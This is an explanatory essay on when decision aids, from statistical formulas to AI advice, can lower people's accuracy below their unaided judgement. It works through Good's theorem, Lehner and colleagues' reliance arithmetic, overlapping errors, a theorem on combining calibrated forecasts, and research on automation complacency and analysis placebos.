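# Can decision aids leave people worse off than their own judgement?

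## What does it mean for a decision aid to leave someone worse off?

A decision aid is a tool that gives advice, a score or an analysis to a person who makes the final choice. Examples include a navigation app that proposes a route, a spreadsheet that compares two mortgages, and a chatbot that a parent consults about a child's rash. At work, a judge may see a risk score before a bail hearing, a radiologist may see software markings on a mammogram, and a pharmacist may get an alert about two drugs that interact. A spam filter is automation rather than a decision aid, because its output takes effect unless somebody steps in.

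At a minimum, people should decide at least as well with a decision aid as they would without it. This requirement compares aided performance with an unaided baseline. The unaided baseline is how well the same people, or comparable ones, decide the same cases without the tool. Aided performance is how well people decide with the tool available, whether or not they follow it. It includes cases where users reject the tool's advice because the tool can still affect those decisions. For example, if reading and rejecting the advice uses up time that the user needed for the problem, aided performance can fall below the baseline.

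### Why people built decision aids

The case for decision aids grew out of evidence against expert judgement. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas and found that the formulas often did better. Robyn Dawes argued in 1979 that even formulas with weights that were crude by a statistician's standards often beat the expert.

By then many studies had found similar results. *Behavioral Decision Theory* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1977) reviewed five years of this research. In one study, bankers and stock-market experts predicted closing prices less accurately than a "know nothing" strategy would have. Other researchers fitted equations to a judge's past ratings and used them to make new ratings. The equations did at least as well as the judges. An equation can do better because it applies the same weights every time,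 while people struggle to apply a rule consistently even after someone has told them the correct one. Dawes and a colleague had also shown that equal weights usually predict well. With equal weights, a judge needs to know only which variables to include, whether each counts for or against, and how to add.

One could read this as a reason to replace the expert. Decision analysts mostly hoped instead to support intuition with models, on a principle that Slovic and colleagues call "divide and conquer". The aid breaks a problem into small parts, the person judges each part, and the model puts the judgements together. Someone choosing a car would rate each car on price, safety and design, state how much each attribute matters, and let the aid compute

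score of a car = (weight of price × rating on price) + (weight of safety × rating on safety) + (weight of design × rating on design).

Another type of aid did the same for uncertain facts. An intelligence analyst estimated how probable each incoming report would be if the enemy planned to attack one target rather than another, and the computer combined the estimates using Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities given new evidence. Fischer, Edwards and Kelly (1978) explained the reasoning behind both designs in *Decision Theoretic Aids for Inference, Evaluation, and Decision Making*, a review funded by the US defence department: people are better at making simple judgements than at aggregating large amounts of information. Fischhoff and Johnson, in *The Possibility of Distributed Decision Making*, later described the field's premise as a division of labour in which significant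 decisions should seldom rest entirely on unaided intuition or on an automated procedure.

The same people saw early on that this could go wrong if users had no good inputs to give the model. Slovic and colleagues warned that "undue respect may be given to garbage produced by high-powered and expensive grinding". The argument also had a gap, because Meehl and Dawes had compared formulas with experts who did not have them. Their results show that formulas are often accurate, but they don't show what an expert will do after reading a formula's answer.

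### Aided against what?

Suppose a user working alone is right in 70% of cases, a tool working alone is right in 80%, and the user is right in 76% with the tool's help. The tool does not leave the user worse off, because it raises their accuracy by six points. The user is still four points less accurate than the tool alone, which may be a reason to automate the task but not to take the tool away from the user.

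Researchers call it augmentation when a person does better with the tool than alone, and complementarity when the person with the tool does better than either the person or the tool alone. The user at 76% has achieved augmentation without complementarity. A team that achieves complementarity also meets the requirement, but a team that doesn't may meet the requirement comfortably or fail it badly.

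Comparing aided users with the tool alone can also mislead in the other direction. Suppose the tool is right in only 60% of cases, and users are right in 70% unaided but 67% with its advice. A report that users "improved on the algorithm by seven points" would be true, even though they would be better off without it.

Popular accounts tend not to distinguish between the baselines. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* concerns doctors, airport screeners and bank staff who override accurate systems. "Worse" appears to mean worse than the system alone, so the doctors could still be doing better than they did before the system arrived. *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (Lehner, Mullin and Cohen, 2013; first appeared in 1989) gives an example in which the user and the aid together do worse than either alone. The aid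 is right 70% of the time, the unaided user 60%, and the two together 55%. The paper derives the 55% from assumptions about how the user handles advice, not from observing real users, but it shows that using a more accurate tool does not guarantee more accurate decisions.

### What counts as worse

So far, "worse" has meant a lower percentage of right answers. That is the usual measure, but it is often a poor one because it gives every mistake the same weight.

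In the earlier example, the tool is right in 80% of cases and the user in 70%. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 cases are routine and 200 are rare. The tool does very well on the routine cases and badly on the rare ones, while the user's accuracy differs less between the two. Suppose also that a mistake does one unit of harm in a routine case and ten units in a rare one.

| | 800 routine cases | 200 rare cases | All 1,000 cases |
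|---|---|---|---|
| Tool's accuracy | 92.5% | 30% | 80% |
| User's accuracy | 72.5% | 60% | 70% |
| Errors if the user always follows the tool | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Errors if the user decides unaided | 220 | 80 | 300 |
| Cost of always following the tool | 60 | 1,400 | 1,460 |
| Cost of deciding unaided | 220 | 800 | 1,020 |

Always following the tool removes a third of the errors but raises the expected loss per case from 1.02 to 1.46, because it prevents 160 routine errors and adds 60 rare, more serious ones. These figures treat a rare error as ten times as serious as a routine one, but the two policies have equal expected loss at a ratio of about 2.7, and the user does better alone at any ratio above that.

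The numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible. A formula can use only the variables its designers gave it, and those may not include what makes a case unusual. A driver who knows that a road flooded this morning has information that an app without flood reports lacks.

In this example, someone who followed the tool in routine cases and ignored it in rare ones would be right 86% of the time, with an expected loss of 0.86. Both figures are better than those for either policy in the table. To benefit from the tool in this way, the user would need advice discrimination, which is the ability to tell the tool's right answers from its wrong ones, or at least the ability to recognise a rare case on sight.

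Cost is one complication, and another is that an average gain can include many individual losses. Among the 200 rare cases, the user alone gets 120 right and the tool gets 60 right, so following the tool means a wrong decision for at least 60 people whose cases the user would have decided correctly. Whether a larger number of people gaining elsewhere can make up for these losses is partly a moral question, which more data about accuracy will not settle.

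An average over users can also hide losses for some of them. A group that averages 70% may consist of novices at 55% and veterans at 85%. If all of them follow the 80% tool, the novices gain 25 points and the veterans lose five. An employer who looks only at the group average sees a clear success, even though a veteran who feels that the tool has made her work worse is correct.

A sound decision is also different from a lucky one. Fischhoff, in *Decision Making*, a chapter on space-station operations from the late 1980s, judges a decision by how well it uses what was known at the time to pursue the decision maker's objectives. A patient who accepts an operation with a 95% survival rate, when she would almost certainly die without it, has chosen well even if she dies. For the same reason, a single outcome can seldom discredit a probability forecast. Many forecasts together can be checked for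 calibration, the match between stated probabilities and frequencies, so about 70% of the events given a 70% probability should happen.

The two standards, good outcomes and good reasoning, can conflict when someone uses a tool. A user who copies a right answer without understanding it gets a good outcome with little or no reasoning. In *Human Decision Making*, a National Research Council chapter from the early 1980s, Fischhoff called for research on how to evaluate aids. How much weight each standard deserves was still an open question then. In practice, the answer often depends on the setting. With thousands of similar cases and a reliable answer key, outcomes are the better guide because luck averages out. For a decision that someone makes once, such as where to build an airport, the quality of the reasoning may be all that anyone can examine.

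### Taking bad advice and refusing good advice

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on AI advice, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. A driver over-relies on a navigation app by following it onto a closed road, and under-relies on it by distrusting a correct detour and staying in a traffic jam.

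Both words describe behaviour, whereas over-trust is a belief that a tool is more reliable than it is, either in general or on the case at hand. Over-trust can lead to over-reliance, but it doesn't always. For example, a doctor may think far too highly of a program and come to no harm during a week when its advice happens to be right. People can also rely on a system without trusting it, because they may have to use it.

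Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a tool's output instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself. It can lead to commission errors, in which the user does something wrong because the tool advised it, and omission errors, in which the user misses something because the tool did not flag it. A nurse commits the first kind if she gives a drug in response to a false alarm. She commits the second if the monitor stays silent and she overlooks a fall in blood pressure that she would have caught on her usual round. Fischhoff's space-station chapter explains that when an alarm sounds, an operator must judge whether to believe the alarm or the system it monitors, and when no alarm sounds, someone must still judge whether all is well. Omission errors are easier to overlook in research because a log of accepted and rejected recommendations does not record cases where the tool made no recommendation.

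Over-reliance does not by itself mean that the tool has left anyone worse off. The user who follows the 80% tool in every case accepts all of its wrong advice, which is as much over-reliance as there can be, and still gains ten points of accuracy. Some of that wrong advice made no difference anyway. If a user's first answer is wrong, the tool's advice is wrong too and the final answer stays wrong, one common scoring method counts an instance of over-reliance. A newer method, which Raees and Papangelis trace to a 2023 paper, leaves such cases out, because the user may simply have agreed with the tool from the start. For the requirement, what matters is the balance between repairs and damage:

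aided accuracy − unaided accuracy = share of cases that change from wrong to right − share of cases that change from right to wrong.

### How to test the requirement

The most direct test is a randomised experiment, in which researchers assign people by chance to decide the same cases with or without the tool, then compare the two groups. Chance assignment matters because people who choose to use a tool may differ from those who do not, for example by being less experienced or facing harder cases. The comparison should include everyone in the aided group, even those who ignored the advice, because the aim is to measure the effect of having the tool available.

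Finding no statistically significant difference between the groups does not prove that the tool is safe. Suppose 200 people in each group make one decision each, and 70% are right without the tool and 69% with it. The difference is far from significant, but the 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, runs from a loss of about ten percentage points to a gain of about eight.

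Medical researchers deal with this by setting a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss they would tolerate, before they see the data. The tool passes if every value in the interval is better than that loss. With a margin of three points, the small study is inconclusive. A study with 5,000 people in each group and the same percentages would give an interval from a loss of 2.8 points to a gain of 0.8, and the tool would pass. The margin also has to use the right measure. In the rare-case example, the policy of always following the tool would pass a test on accuracy but fail a test on expected loss with any modest margin.

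Many experiments use a cheaper design in which each participant answers first, then sees the advice and may revise. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used this design, at least in part. Because the first answer is a baseline for the same person on the same case, researchers can directly count how often people corrected a wrong answer after seeing the advice and how often they abandoned a right one. But the design also makes people think before they see the advice, which they don't have to do in a workplace where the advice is on the screen from the start. It may therefore miss the harm that comes from never forming a view of one's own. Only about five of the 22 experiments measured how advice affected accuracy compared with no advice. Raees and Papangelis selected experiments that measured reliance, so these counts may not hold for the field as a whole. Still,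 a study can report over-reliance in detail without showing whether its participants needed the tool.

It is even harder to test whether an aid leaves people worse off outside the laboratory. Fischer and colleagues reviewed applications of decision aids in the field and concluded that "no one is in a position to say if, or by how much" actual decisions had improved. Busy commanders would not run their operations as experiments, there was often no objective standard for a right decision, and the decisions most worth aiding tended to occur only once. User satisfaction is not an adequate substitute for a trial. Fischhoff and Johnson observed that people have enough experience to judge the quality of toothpaste and politicians, but advice is hard to evaluate when its source is unfamiliar and the user does not know what makes the problem difficult.

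## How can advice lower accuracy when free information should never hurt?

A user can always ignore a tool's advice, so it seems that having the advice could never leave anyone worse off. The statistician Leonard Savage argued this about evidence in general, because "the person is free to ignore the observation" (quoted by Wheeler in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*). I. J. Good published a short proof in 1967, although Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in the 1920s, according to Skyrms in *The Value of Knowledge*.

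Yet Lehner and colleagues calculated that a user can do worse with a tool than alone, even when the tool is more accurate than the user. Their arithmetic and Good's proof are both sound, but the conclusions differ because they rest on different assumptions about the user.

### Good's theorem

Good's decider has a probability for each way the world might be and a utility for each outcome, which measures how good it would be. She chooses the act with the highest expected utility, the average of its possible utilities weighted by their probabilities. When she learns a fact, she conditionalises, which means her new probability for any event is the one she already gave it on the assumption that the fact was true. Good proved that such a person never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before she chooses, and that she expects to do better if the evidence might improve her choice.

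Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* illustrates the proof with a race between two horses, A and B. A bet on either horse wins $1 or loses $2, and the bettor thinks the horses are equally likely to win. She also thinks A has a three-quarters chance of winning if it rains, and B has a three-quarters chance if the sun shines. Rain and sunshine are equally likely, and she can hear an accurate weather report for free before she bets.

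| Expected gain | Rain | Sunshine | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on A | $0.25 | −$1.25 | −$0.50 |
| Bet on B | −$1.25 | $0.25 | −$0.50 |
| Don't bet | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Without the weather report, she has to choose a single row and take its average, so her best option is not to bet. With the report, she can choose the best entry in each column, and she expects to gain 25 cents. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, explain the proof as a comparison between the average of the maximums and the maximum of the averages:

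Σₑ P(e) × maxₐ EU(a given e) ≥ maxₐ Σₑ P(e) × EU(a given e).

Here e stands for what she might learn, a for an act open to her, and EU for expected utility. The left side can't be smaller than the right, because someone who has heard the report can still choose the same act whatever it says.

By the same reasoning, a poor decision aid does not lower an ideal user's accuracy. Suppose that 60% of cases are type A and the rest are type B, and that a tool identifies either type correctly 55% of the time. The tool correctly answers B with probability 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.22 and wrongly answers B with probability 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.27. Type A is therefore still more likely when the tool answers B, so the ideal user picks A whatever the tool answers. She is right in 60% of cases, just as she would be without the tool, while a user who always followed it would be right in only 55%.

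With a tool that is right 70% of the time, the two probabilities become 0.28 and 0.18. She now follows the tool when its answer is B, and both she and the obedient user are right in 70% of cases. She starts following it on B once its accuracy passes 60%, the score she can get by always picking A. She could also benefit from a tool that is right only 30% of the time, by doing the opposite of what it recommends.

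In these examples the user knows how accurate the tool is. Good's theorem does not require that, because it concerns what she expects given her own probabilities. If she believes that the 55% tool is right 70% of the time, she will follow it and expect to score 70%. She will actually score 55%, five points less than without it. Over-trust can therefore leave even a perfectly consistent reasoner worse off.

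Neth, citing a later paper by Good, notes that the theorem's argument also fails when one person decides whether another should receive information. For example, a hospital manager may know that a tool is right 55% of the time, while her staff believe it is right 70% of the time. She should expect the tool to lower their accuracy, although each of them expects to gain from it.

### Exceptions to the theorem

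Philosophers have found several situations in which Good's theorem fails. The theorem assumes that looking at the information is free, meaning that it takes no time or money and does not change how much the outcomes are worth. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives the example of someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography, who would enjoy the novel less after reading a plot summary. Looking must also not change the facts. Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check, which uses it up.

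The decider must also be certain that she will conditionalise after looking and then choose the best act. Neth argues that nobody should be certain of this. In one of his examples, Ann can see how a coin of unknown bias lands before she bets on the next toss. Whichever side it lands on, she should think that side has a two-thirds chance next time. She can decline to bet, make a small bet that wins or loses $1, or a large one that wins $2 or loses $10.

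If Ann updates correctly, she will make the small bet and expect to gain a third of a dollar. If she overreacts and becomes 95% sure of the next toss, she will prefer the large bet, which by her current estimate loses $2 on average. (Neth uses 90%, but at that figure the two bets would look equally good to her.) Ann should therefore refuse to look if she thinks her chance of overreacting is more than one in seven.

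Bradley and Steele consider people whose beliefs are too vague to express as a single probability. Two urns hold ten marbles each, with ten black and ten white between them in unknown proportions. A coin toss selects an urn, and a bet on a marble drawn from it wins 3 for black and loses 1 for white. Before anyone knows which urn was selected, the chance of black is one half, so the bet is worth 1 on average. But someone who learns which urn it is may be able to say only that the chance of black lies between 0 and 1. If she judges every bet by its worst possible expected value, she will now turn this one down, so she would pay to avoid finding out which urn it is. Bradley and Steele defend a more permissive rule, which allows people to avoid free evidence but never requires it.

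Knowledge can also leave someone worse off because of how other people react to it. Wheeler gives an example from game theory in which a player earns 2 if neither side knows the state of the world, but at most 1.5 if she alone knows it. She earns less because her opponent knows that she is informed and plays differently.

For somebody reading a risk score, the attention it takes and the danger of overreacting matter more than the examples with urns and opponents. Neth describes a patient who learns that a marker in her blood has risen but is still in the normal range. She may mistake a random fluctuation for a worrying trend and ask for an unnecessary test. If she knows that she tends to do this, she has a good reason not to look at the result.

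### Accepting half the advice at random

Lehner and colleagues start from a user who has limited time and cannot tell when the tool is wrong. The tool is right in 70% of cases, and the user alone is right in 60%. The user reads each recommendation, thinks about it and accepts it half the time, but is no more likely to accept right advice than wrong advice. After rejecting a recommendation, the user has to solve the problem in the time that remains and is right in only 40% of those cases. Overall accuracy is

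0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.55.

If considering the advice took no time, the user would be right in 60% of the cases where they reject it, and overall accuracy would be 65%. That is lower than the tool's 70% but higher than the user's accuracy alone. The time spent on advice that the user then rejects lowers accuracy by another ten points, leaving the user less accurate than they would be without the tool.

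The result depends on how much advice the user accepts. If a is the share accepted, the user breaks even when

0.7a + 0.4(1 − a) = 0.6,

which gives a = 2/3. Anyone who accepts less than two thirds of the advice would do better not to read it. If rejecting the advice reduced accuracy to 50% rather than 40%, the break-even share would be one half.

Accuracy rises in a straight line from 40% for a user who reads and rejects everything to 70% for one who accepts everything. Lehner and colleagues conclude that users who can't distinguish right advice from wrong should either routinely accept it or routinely ignore it. Here they should accept it, because the tool is more accurate than they are. Such users lower their accuracy by judging each recommendation on its merits, even though doing so sounds more responsible.

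This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, because two of its conditions are not met. The advice is not free, since reading it takes time that the user needs for the problem. The user also fails to maximise expected accuracy, since a maximiser with the same information would accept every recommendation.

People might reject this much advice even from a tool that is better than they are. Lehner and colleagues argue that people are unlikely to hand their decisions over to a fallible algorithm, even if they know it has a better record. Experiments can measure how much advice people accept in practice and how much of it is wrong.

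Another objection is that rejected advice can still be useful, because a program that displays its reasoning may help the user start on the problem. Lehner and colleagues answer that the program could display the same information without recommending anything. This is a fair point about recommendations, but it does not settle whether the tool as a whole leaves the user worse off. If seeing the program's reasoning raised the user's accuracy after rejecting advice from 40% to 50%, the user in their example would be right in 60% of cases, and so no worse off than without the program.

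### Telling right advice from wrong

The results change if the user has some ability to tell the tool's right answers from its wrong ones. Lehner and colleagues suppose that the user now accepts 70% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, with everything else as before.

| | Share of cases | User's final accuracy | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool right, advice accepted | 49% | 100% | 0.490 |
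| Tool right, advice rejected | 21% | 40% | 0.084 |
| Tool wrong, advice accepted | 9% | 0% | 0 |
| Tool wrong, advice rejected | 21% | 40% | 0.084 |
| All cases | 100% | | 0.658 |

The user's accuracy rises from 55% to about 66%. Part of the gain comes from accepting 58% of the advice rather than 50%. Accepting 58% at random would give 57.4% accuracy, so discrimination between good and bad advice accounts for about eight of the eleven points.

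The user now does better than alone but still worse than the tool. Suppose the user accepts a share d of right advice and rejects the same share of wrong advice. Accuracy is then 0.28 + 0.54d, which reaches the unaided baseline of 60% when d is about 59% and the tool's 70% when d is about 78%. In this example, a modest ability to spot errors is therefore enough to avoid harm, but complementarity (higher accuracy than either the user or the tool alone) takes considerably more.

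Lehner and colleagues thought it safest to assume that users cannot discriminate between good and bad advice unless there is strong evidence that they can. They argued that assuming otherwise would credit the weaker problem solver with detecting the stronger one's errors before working on the problem. That argument goes too far, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding one. For example, someone stuck on a crossword clue can still see that a suggested word has too many letters. A user may also have information that the tool lacks. But some users may have neither advantage, and being confident that they can spot errors does not prove that they can.

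A tool can help people who are more accurate than it is if its errors are easy to spot. In another of the paper's examples, the tool is right in only 55% of cases, but the user accepts 90% of its right answers and 10% of its wrong ones. Together they are right in 68% of cases, slightly more than the user achieved with the 70% tool, so a buyer who compared the tools only by their own accuracy would choose the less helpful one.

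Users can also benefit from knowing their own limits. Suppose that before each case the user predicts whether they can solve it alone, and that the prediction is right 70% of the time. They work alone if they expect to succeed and otherwise take the tool's advice. If making the prediction takes no time and the tool's errors are unrelated to the user's, the result is

0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.742.

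The first term covers cases that the user keeps and gets right. The second covers cases that the user could have solved but gives to the tool, which also gets them right. The third covers cases that only the tool can solve. With the tool, the user reaches 74% accuracy, which is higher than either achieves alone.

Users may be able to learn, with little effort, to recognise some of the cases in which a decision aid is wrong. Lehner and colleagues cite a 1987 experiment by Lehner and Zirk in which even a basic understanding of how an expert system worked could greatly improve performance. They also complain that few designers try to help users recognise when a tool is likely to fail, and that developers who want an organisation to adopt their product have little incentive to advertise its weaknesses.

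### When the user and the tool make the same mistakes

Rejecting wrong advice helps only if the user can find the right answer instead. So far, the assumption has been that the user is equally likely to solve a problem whether the tool is right or wrong about it. In practice, the user and the tool may get the same problems wrong, especially if designers built the tool to imitate human experts.

Take the extreme case, in which the tool is right wherever the user would be right. The user's 60% then lies entirely inside the tool's 70%. When the tool is right, the user would be right in 0.6/0.7, or about 86%, of cases, and when the tool is wrong the user would never be right. A user who accepts 70% of right advice and 30% of wrong advice, and loses no time, is right in

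0.49 + 0.21 × 0.86 + 0.21 × 0 = 0.67

of cases. The last term is zero because the user correctly rejects this wrong advice and then gets the answer wrong anyway.

Lehner and colleagues describe the effect of this overlap as small, but their comparison is inconsistent. They compare 0.67 with 0.68, although their earlier figure for the discriminating user was 0.66. That figure counted the time lost after a rejection, which the 0.67 leaves out. Without lost time in either case, the figure for independent errors is 0.742, which happens to equal the figure for the user who predicts their own success. The overlap therefore lowers the figure by seven points rather than one.

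| Overlap between errors | Accuracy with no time lost | Accuracy with time lost |
|---|---|---|
| Tool is right wherever the user would be | 67% | 61% |
| Errors are independent | 74% | 66% |
| User would be right wherever the tool is wrong | 79% | 73% |

Within each column, neither the user's accuracy nor the tool's changes from row to row, and the user recognises wrong advice equally well throughout. Only the overlap between their errors changes. When the overlap is greatest and the user loses time, the user gains just one point over the unaided baseline. When the overlap is least, the user is more accurate than the tool even after losing time.

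An evaluation that reports only the tool's accuracy and the user's accuracy doesn't show how much their errors overlap. In the first row, nobody could do better than the tool by combining their answers, because the user is never right when the tool is wrong. With independent errors, at least one of the two is right in 88% of cases, so there is much more to gain. Lehner and colleagues used their result to question the popular idea that a decision aid should mimic a human expert, and the corrected figures strengthen their argument.

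### Why calibrated forecasts are not enough

A user and a tool could try to solve the problem by stating how sure they are, then averaging their forecasts or following the more confident one. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that no such rule is safe in general, even if both are calibrated.

Peng and colleagues consider two or more agents, human or machine, who each give a probability that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes. Each agent is calibrated and, when working alone, answers yes if its probability is above one half. A collaboration strategy is a fixed rule that turns the agents' forecasts into a single yes or no. Peng and colleagues call a strategy reliable if it is at least as accurate as the least accurate agent in every setting. They proved that any reliable strategy must always follow the same agent, except possibly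 when another agent is certain. Any other strategy will, in at least one setting, be less accurate than every agent.

Suppose a doctor and a program each estimate the probability that a patient has an infection. The clinic sees three kinds of patient equally often.

| | First kind | Second kind | Third kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's forecast | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Program's forecast | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
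| Average forecast | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.3 |
| Share infected | 60% | 60% | 0% |

The doctor is calibrated. Of the patients she gives a probability of 0.6, 60% have the infection. She gives 0.3 to the second and third kinds of patient, and 30% of those patients combined have it. The program is calibrated for the same reason.

Working alone, the doctor diagnoses an infection only in the first kind of patient. She is right about 60% of the first kind, 40% of the second and all of the third, or 66.7% overall. The program is also right 66.7% of the time. The average of their two forecasts never reaches one half, so a clinic that used it would diagnose nobody and would be right only 60% of the time. Following whichever forecast is more confident also gives 60%, because a forecast of 0.3 is further from one half than a forecast of 0.6.

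In this clinic, the best rule is to diagnose an infection if either forecast is above one half, which gives an accuracy of 73.3%. But the same rule can fail badly elsewhere. At a second clinic, the doctor's and the program's forecasts for the three kinds of patient are (0.6, 0.3), (0.3, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.6), and the infection rates are 30%, 30% and 90%, respectively. Both are again calibrated.

| Rule | First clinic | Second clinic |
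|---|---|---|
| Follow the doctor, or follow the program | 66.7% | 63.3% |
| Average the forecasts | 60.0% | 76.7% |
| Diagnose if either forecast is above one half | 73.3% | 50.0% |

When the doctor's forecast is 0.6 and the program's is 0.3, the patient probably has the infection at the first clinic and probably doesn't at the second. The two forecasts alone aren't enough to tell whether infection is likely, even though both forecasters are honest and calibrated. Calibration describes how often the infection occurs among all patients given a certain forecast, and that rate can be different among those for whom the other forecaster disagrees.

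Peng and colleagues generalise this idea in their proof. For any rule that ever overrules an agent, they construct a setting in which the forecasts that lead it to do so occur exactly where its answer is wrong. They keep each agent calibrated by adding a case that looks the same to that agent but has the opposite true answer. The rule is then less accurate than the agent it overruled and no more accurate than the others. Mixing one such setting for each agent makes the rule less accurate than every agent.

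Certainty is an exception because a calibrated agent who gives a probability of 0 or 1 is always right, whatever anyone else thinks. High confidence is not enough. If a calibrated doctor gives 100 patients a 95% chance of infection, five of them don't have it, and those could be the same five on whom the program disagrees. Peng and colleagues suggest letting one party decide while the other intervenes only to correct obvious mistakes. This is guaranteed to be safe only if the second party's certainty is justified. The theorem doesn't apply to a user who feels certain but is wrong in one case out of ten, because that user isn't calibrated.

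The theorem covers the worst case and does not show that averaging usually fails. In the second clinic, averaging works very well. The theorem also concerns fixed rules for yes-or-no decisions and counts every mistake equally. Peng and colleagues point out that averaging is safe by another measure, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. At the first clinic, averaging improves this score from 0.22 to 0.205 (lower is better), although it reduces the share of right decisions. Averaging would therefore help a clinic that wants good probabilities but hurt one that must use the one-half cut-off to decide whom to treat.

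If three people are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 78.4% of the time. This is the principle behind Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, and some decision aids are designed to use it. But a doctor and a program that study the same scan may well make the same mistakes.

The alternative is to collect data on the cases in which the two disagree. The first clinic could look up past patients to whom the doctor gave 0.6 and the program gave 0.3, and find that 60% of them had the infection. The second clinic would find 30%. Each could then choose the rule that suits its patients. With accurate records, Good's theorem again guarantees that a user who knows how forecasts and outcomes are related will do no worse on average by looking at a free second forecast. But Peng and colleagues observe that the usual practice of showing people an algorithm's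 forecast and leaving them to combine it with their own guarantees neither independent errors nor any knowledge of how the errors overlap.

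## Why do people stop checking what a tool tells them?

A user can reject wrong advice only after noticing that it might be wrong. In the examples so far, users considered every recommendation, even if they judged it badly. In practice, many users stop looking closely at what a tool tells them. Researchers have proposed several explanations, and not all imply that the user is making a mistake.

### Attention goes to other tasks

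If a tool is wrong once in 200 cases, someone who checks every output will almost always find nothing wrong, and each check takes time from other work. Researchers who study how people use machines use the word "complacency" for the poor monitoring that often follows.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published the first evidence of how complacency about automation affects performance in 1993. Their participants flew a simple flight simulation, steering and managing the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the engines for faults. The routine missed some faults, which participants had to catch. For some people the routine's reliability stayed constant, and for others it alternated between high and low. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at detecting the faults it missed than people with the variable one.

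In a second condition, participants only had to monitor the system. They detected failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference. People could therefore recognise the failures when they looked for them, but they looked less when they had other work to do and the routine behaved predictably.

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the later research and concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated task for the operator's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not remove it. Most of this work studied people monitoring machines rather than reading advice, but a doctor with a full waiting room also has to divide her attention between a program's output and her other work.

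If people check a tool less as it improves, they lose some of the benefit. As an invented example, suppose one tool is wrong in 10% of cases and its users catch and correct 80% of the errors, so 2% of their final decisions are wrong. A better tool is wrong in only 3% of cases, but its users check less and correct only 10% of the errors, so 2.7% of their final decisions are wrong. However, a tool could improve so much that nobody needs to check it.

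### What a tool leaves out

Even a careful user may check only what is on the screen. If a spreadsheet omits a cost, the total can be wrong even though every line is correct.

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied how well people notice such gaps. A fault tree is a diagram that branches from a failure into its possible causes, and engineers use it to estimate how likely a system is to fail. The tree in this study showed why a car might not start. Its main branches included the battery, the fuel system, the starting system, the ignition and vandalism, and a last branch covered "all other problems". Participants estimated what share of failures belonged to each branch.

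Some participants saw a shorter tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. People with the full tree had put about 39% of failures in those three branches and another 8% under "all other problems". People with the shorter tree should therefore have put about 47% under "all other problems", but they put only 14% there. They assigned most of the missing share to the branches they could still see. Experienced mechanics, who knew about ignition systems, also underestimated how much was missing.

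Fischhoff and colleagues concluded that people were "quite insensitive" to what the tree left out. They also found that a cause seemed more important to people when the tree showed it as two branches instead of one. Adding more detail had only small effects. A designer can therefore change a user's judgement without stating anything false, by choosing what to list and how to divide it.

People may stop checking a fault tree because they trust whoever drew it. A user can reasonably assume that anything a competent engineer left out probably doesn't matter much. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested this explanation by varying how credible the tree's source seemed. They also tested whether people were unsure which branch a cause belonged to, and whether they failed to think of causes missing from the tree. They identified failure to think of missing causes as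 a broad threat to estimates of this kind, with ambiguous branches adding to the problem.

The same thing can happen with a list of options. Fischhoff observes in his space-station chapter that people overlook alternatives that should be obvious without realising how much they have missed, so they overestimate how thorough their analysis is. A manager who asks a program to compare three suppliers may check the comparison closely without considering a fourth.

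### Analysis can feel useful without being useful

People may not notice that a tool is not helping them, because an unhelpful tool can still feel helpful. Fred Davis and Jeffrey Kottemann tested this with what-if analysis, in which a planner changes a number in a model and sees how the projected result changes. In two experiments published in 1994, participants planned production for a simulated factory. They rated what-if analysis as more effective than planning without it, although it did not improve their performance.

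Davis, Kottemann and a colleague explained this as an illusion of control, the tendency to overestimate one's influence over outcomes. A what-if model calculates the consequences of whatever plan the user enters, but it doesn't find the best plan and can't remove uncertainty about future demand. Still, a planner who has tried 20 plans and watched the projected cost fall has good reason to feel she is making progress, even if her final plan is no better than her first guess would have been.

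Douglas Hubbard and Douglas Samuelson make a broader version of this argument in *Analysis Placebos* (2009). They compare some methods of decision analysis to the brandy that people once gave freezing climbers, which made them feel warmer but lose heat faster. They borrow a distinction from the decision scientist Robert Clemen, who calls a method strongly effective if it measurably improves outcomes, such as profits or accident rates, and weakly effective if it only makes users satisfied with the process or its results. Clemen found almost no research that compared decision analysis with other techniques by the stronger standard.

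A 2007 experiment tested the Analytic Hierarchy Process, a popular method in which users compare criteria two at a time and software turns the comparisons into weights. Teams chose applicants for college admission, and the researchers already knew which choices were best. Teams that used the method chose no better than the others, and sometimes worse, but they were more satisfied with their decisions.

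Hubbard and Samuelson acknowledge that a single admissions task can't show how the method performs in business. Hubbard also runs a consulting firm, and some of the evidence for the methods he prefers comes from his own book. Still, the experiment supports the earlier warning against judging a tool by its users' satisfaction. Other studies they cite found that gathering information and talking to others can keep raising confidence after decisions have stopped improving. Because users feel helped immediately, while the results of a decision may take years to appear, they have little reason to start checking.

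### Confident answers and shared responsibility

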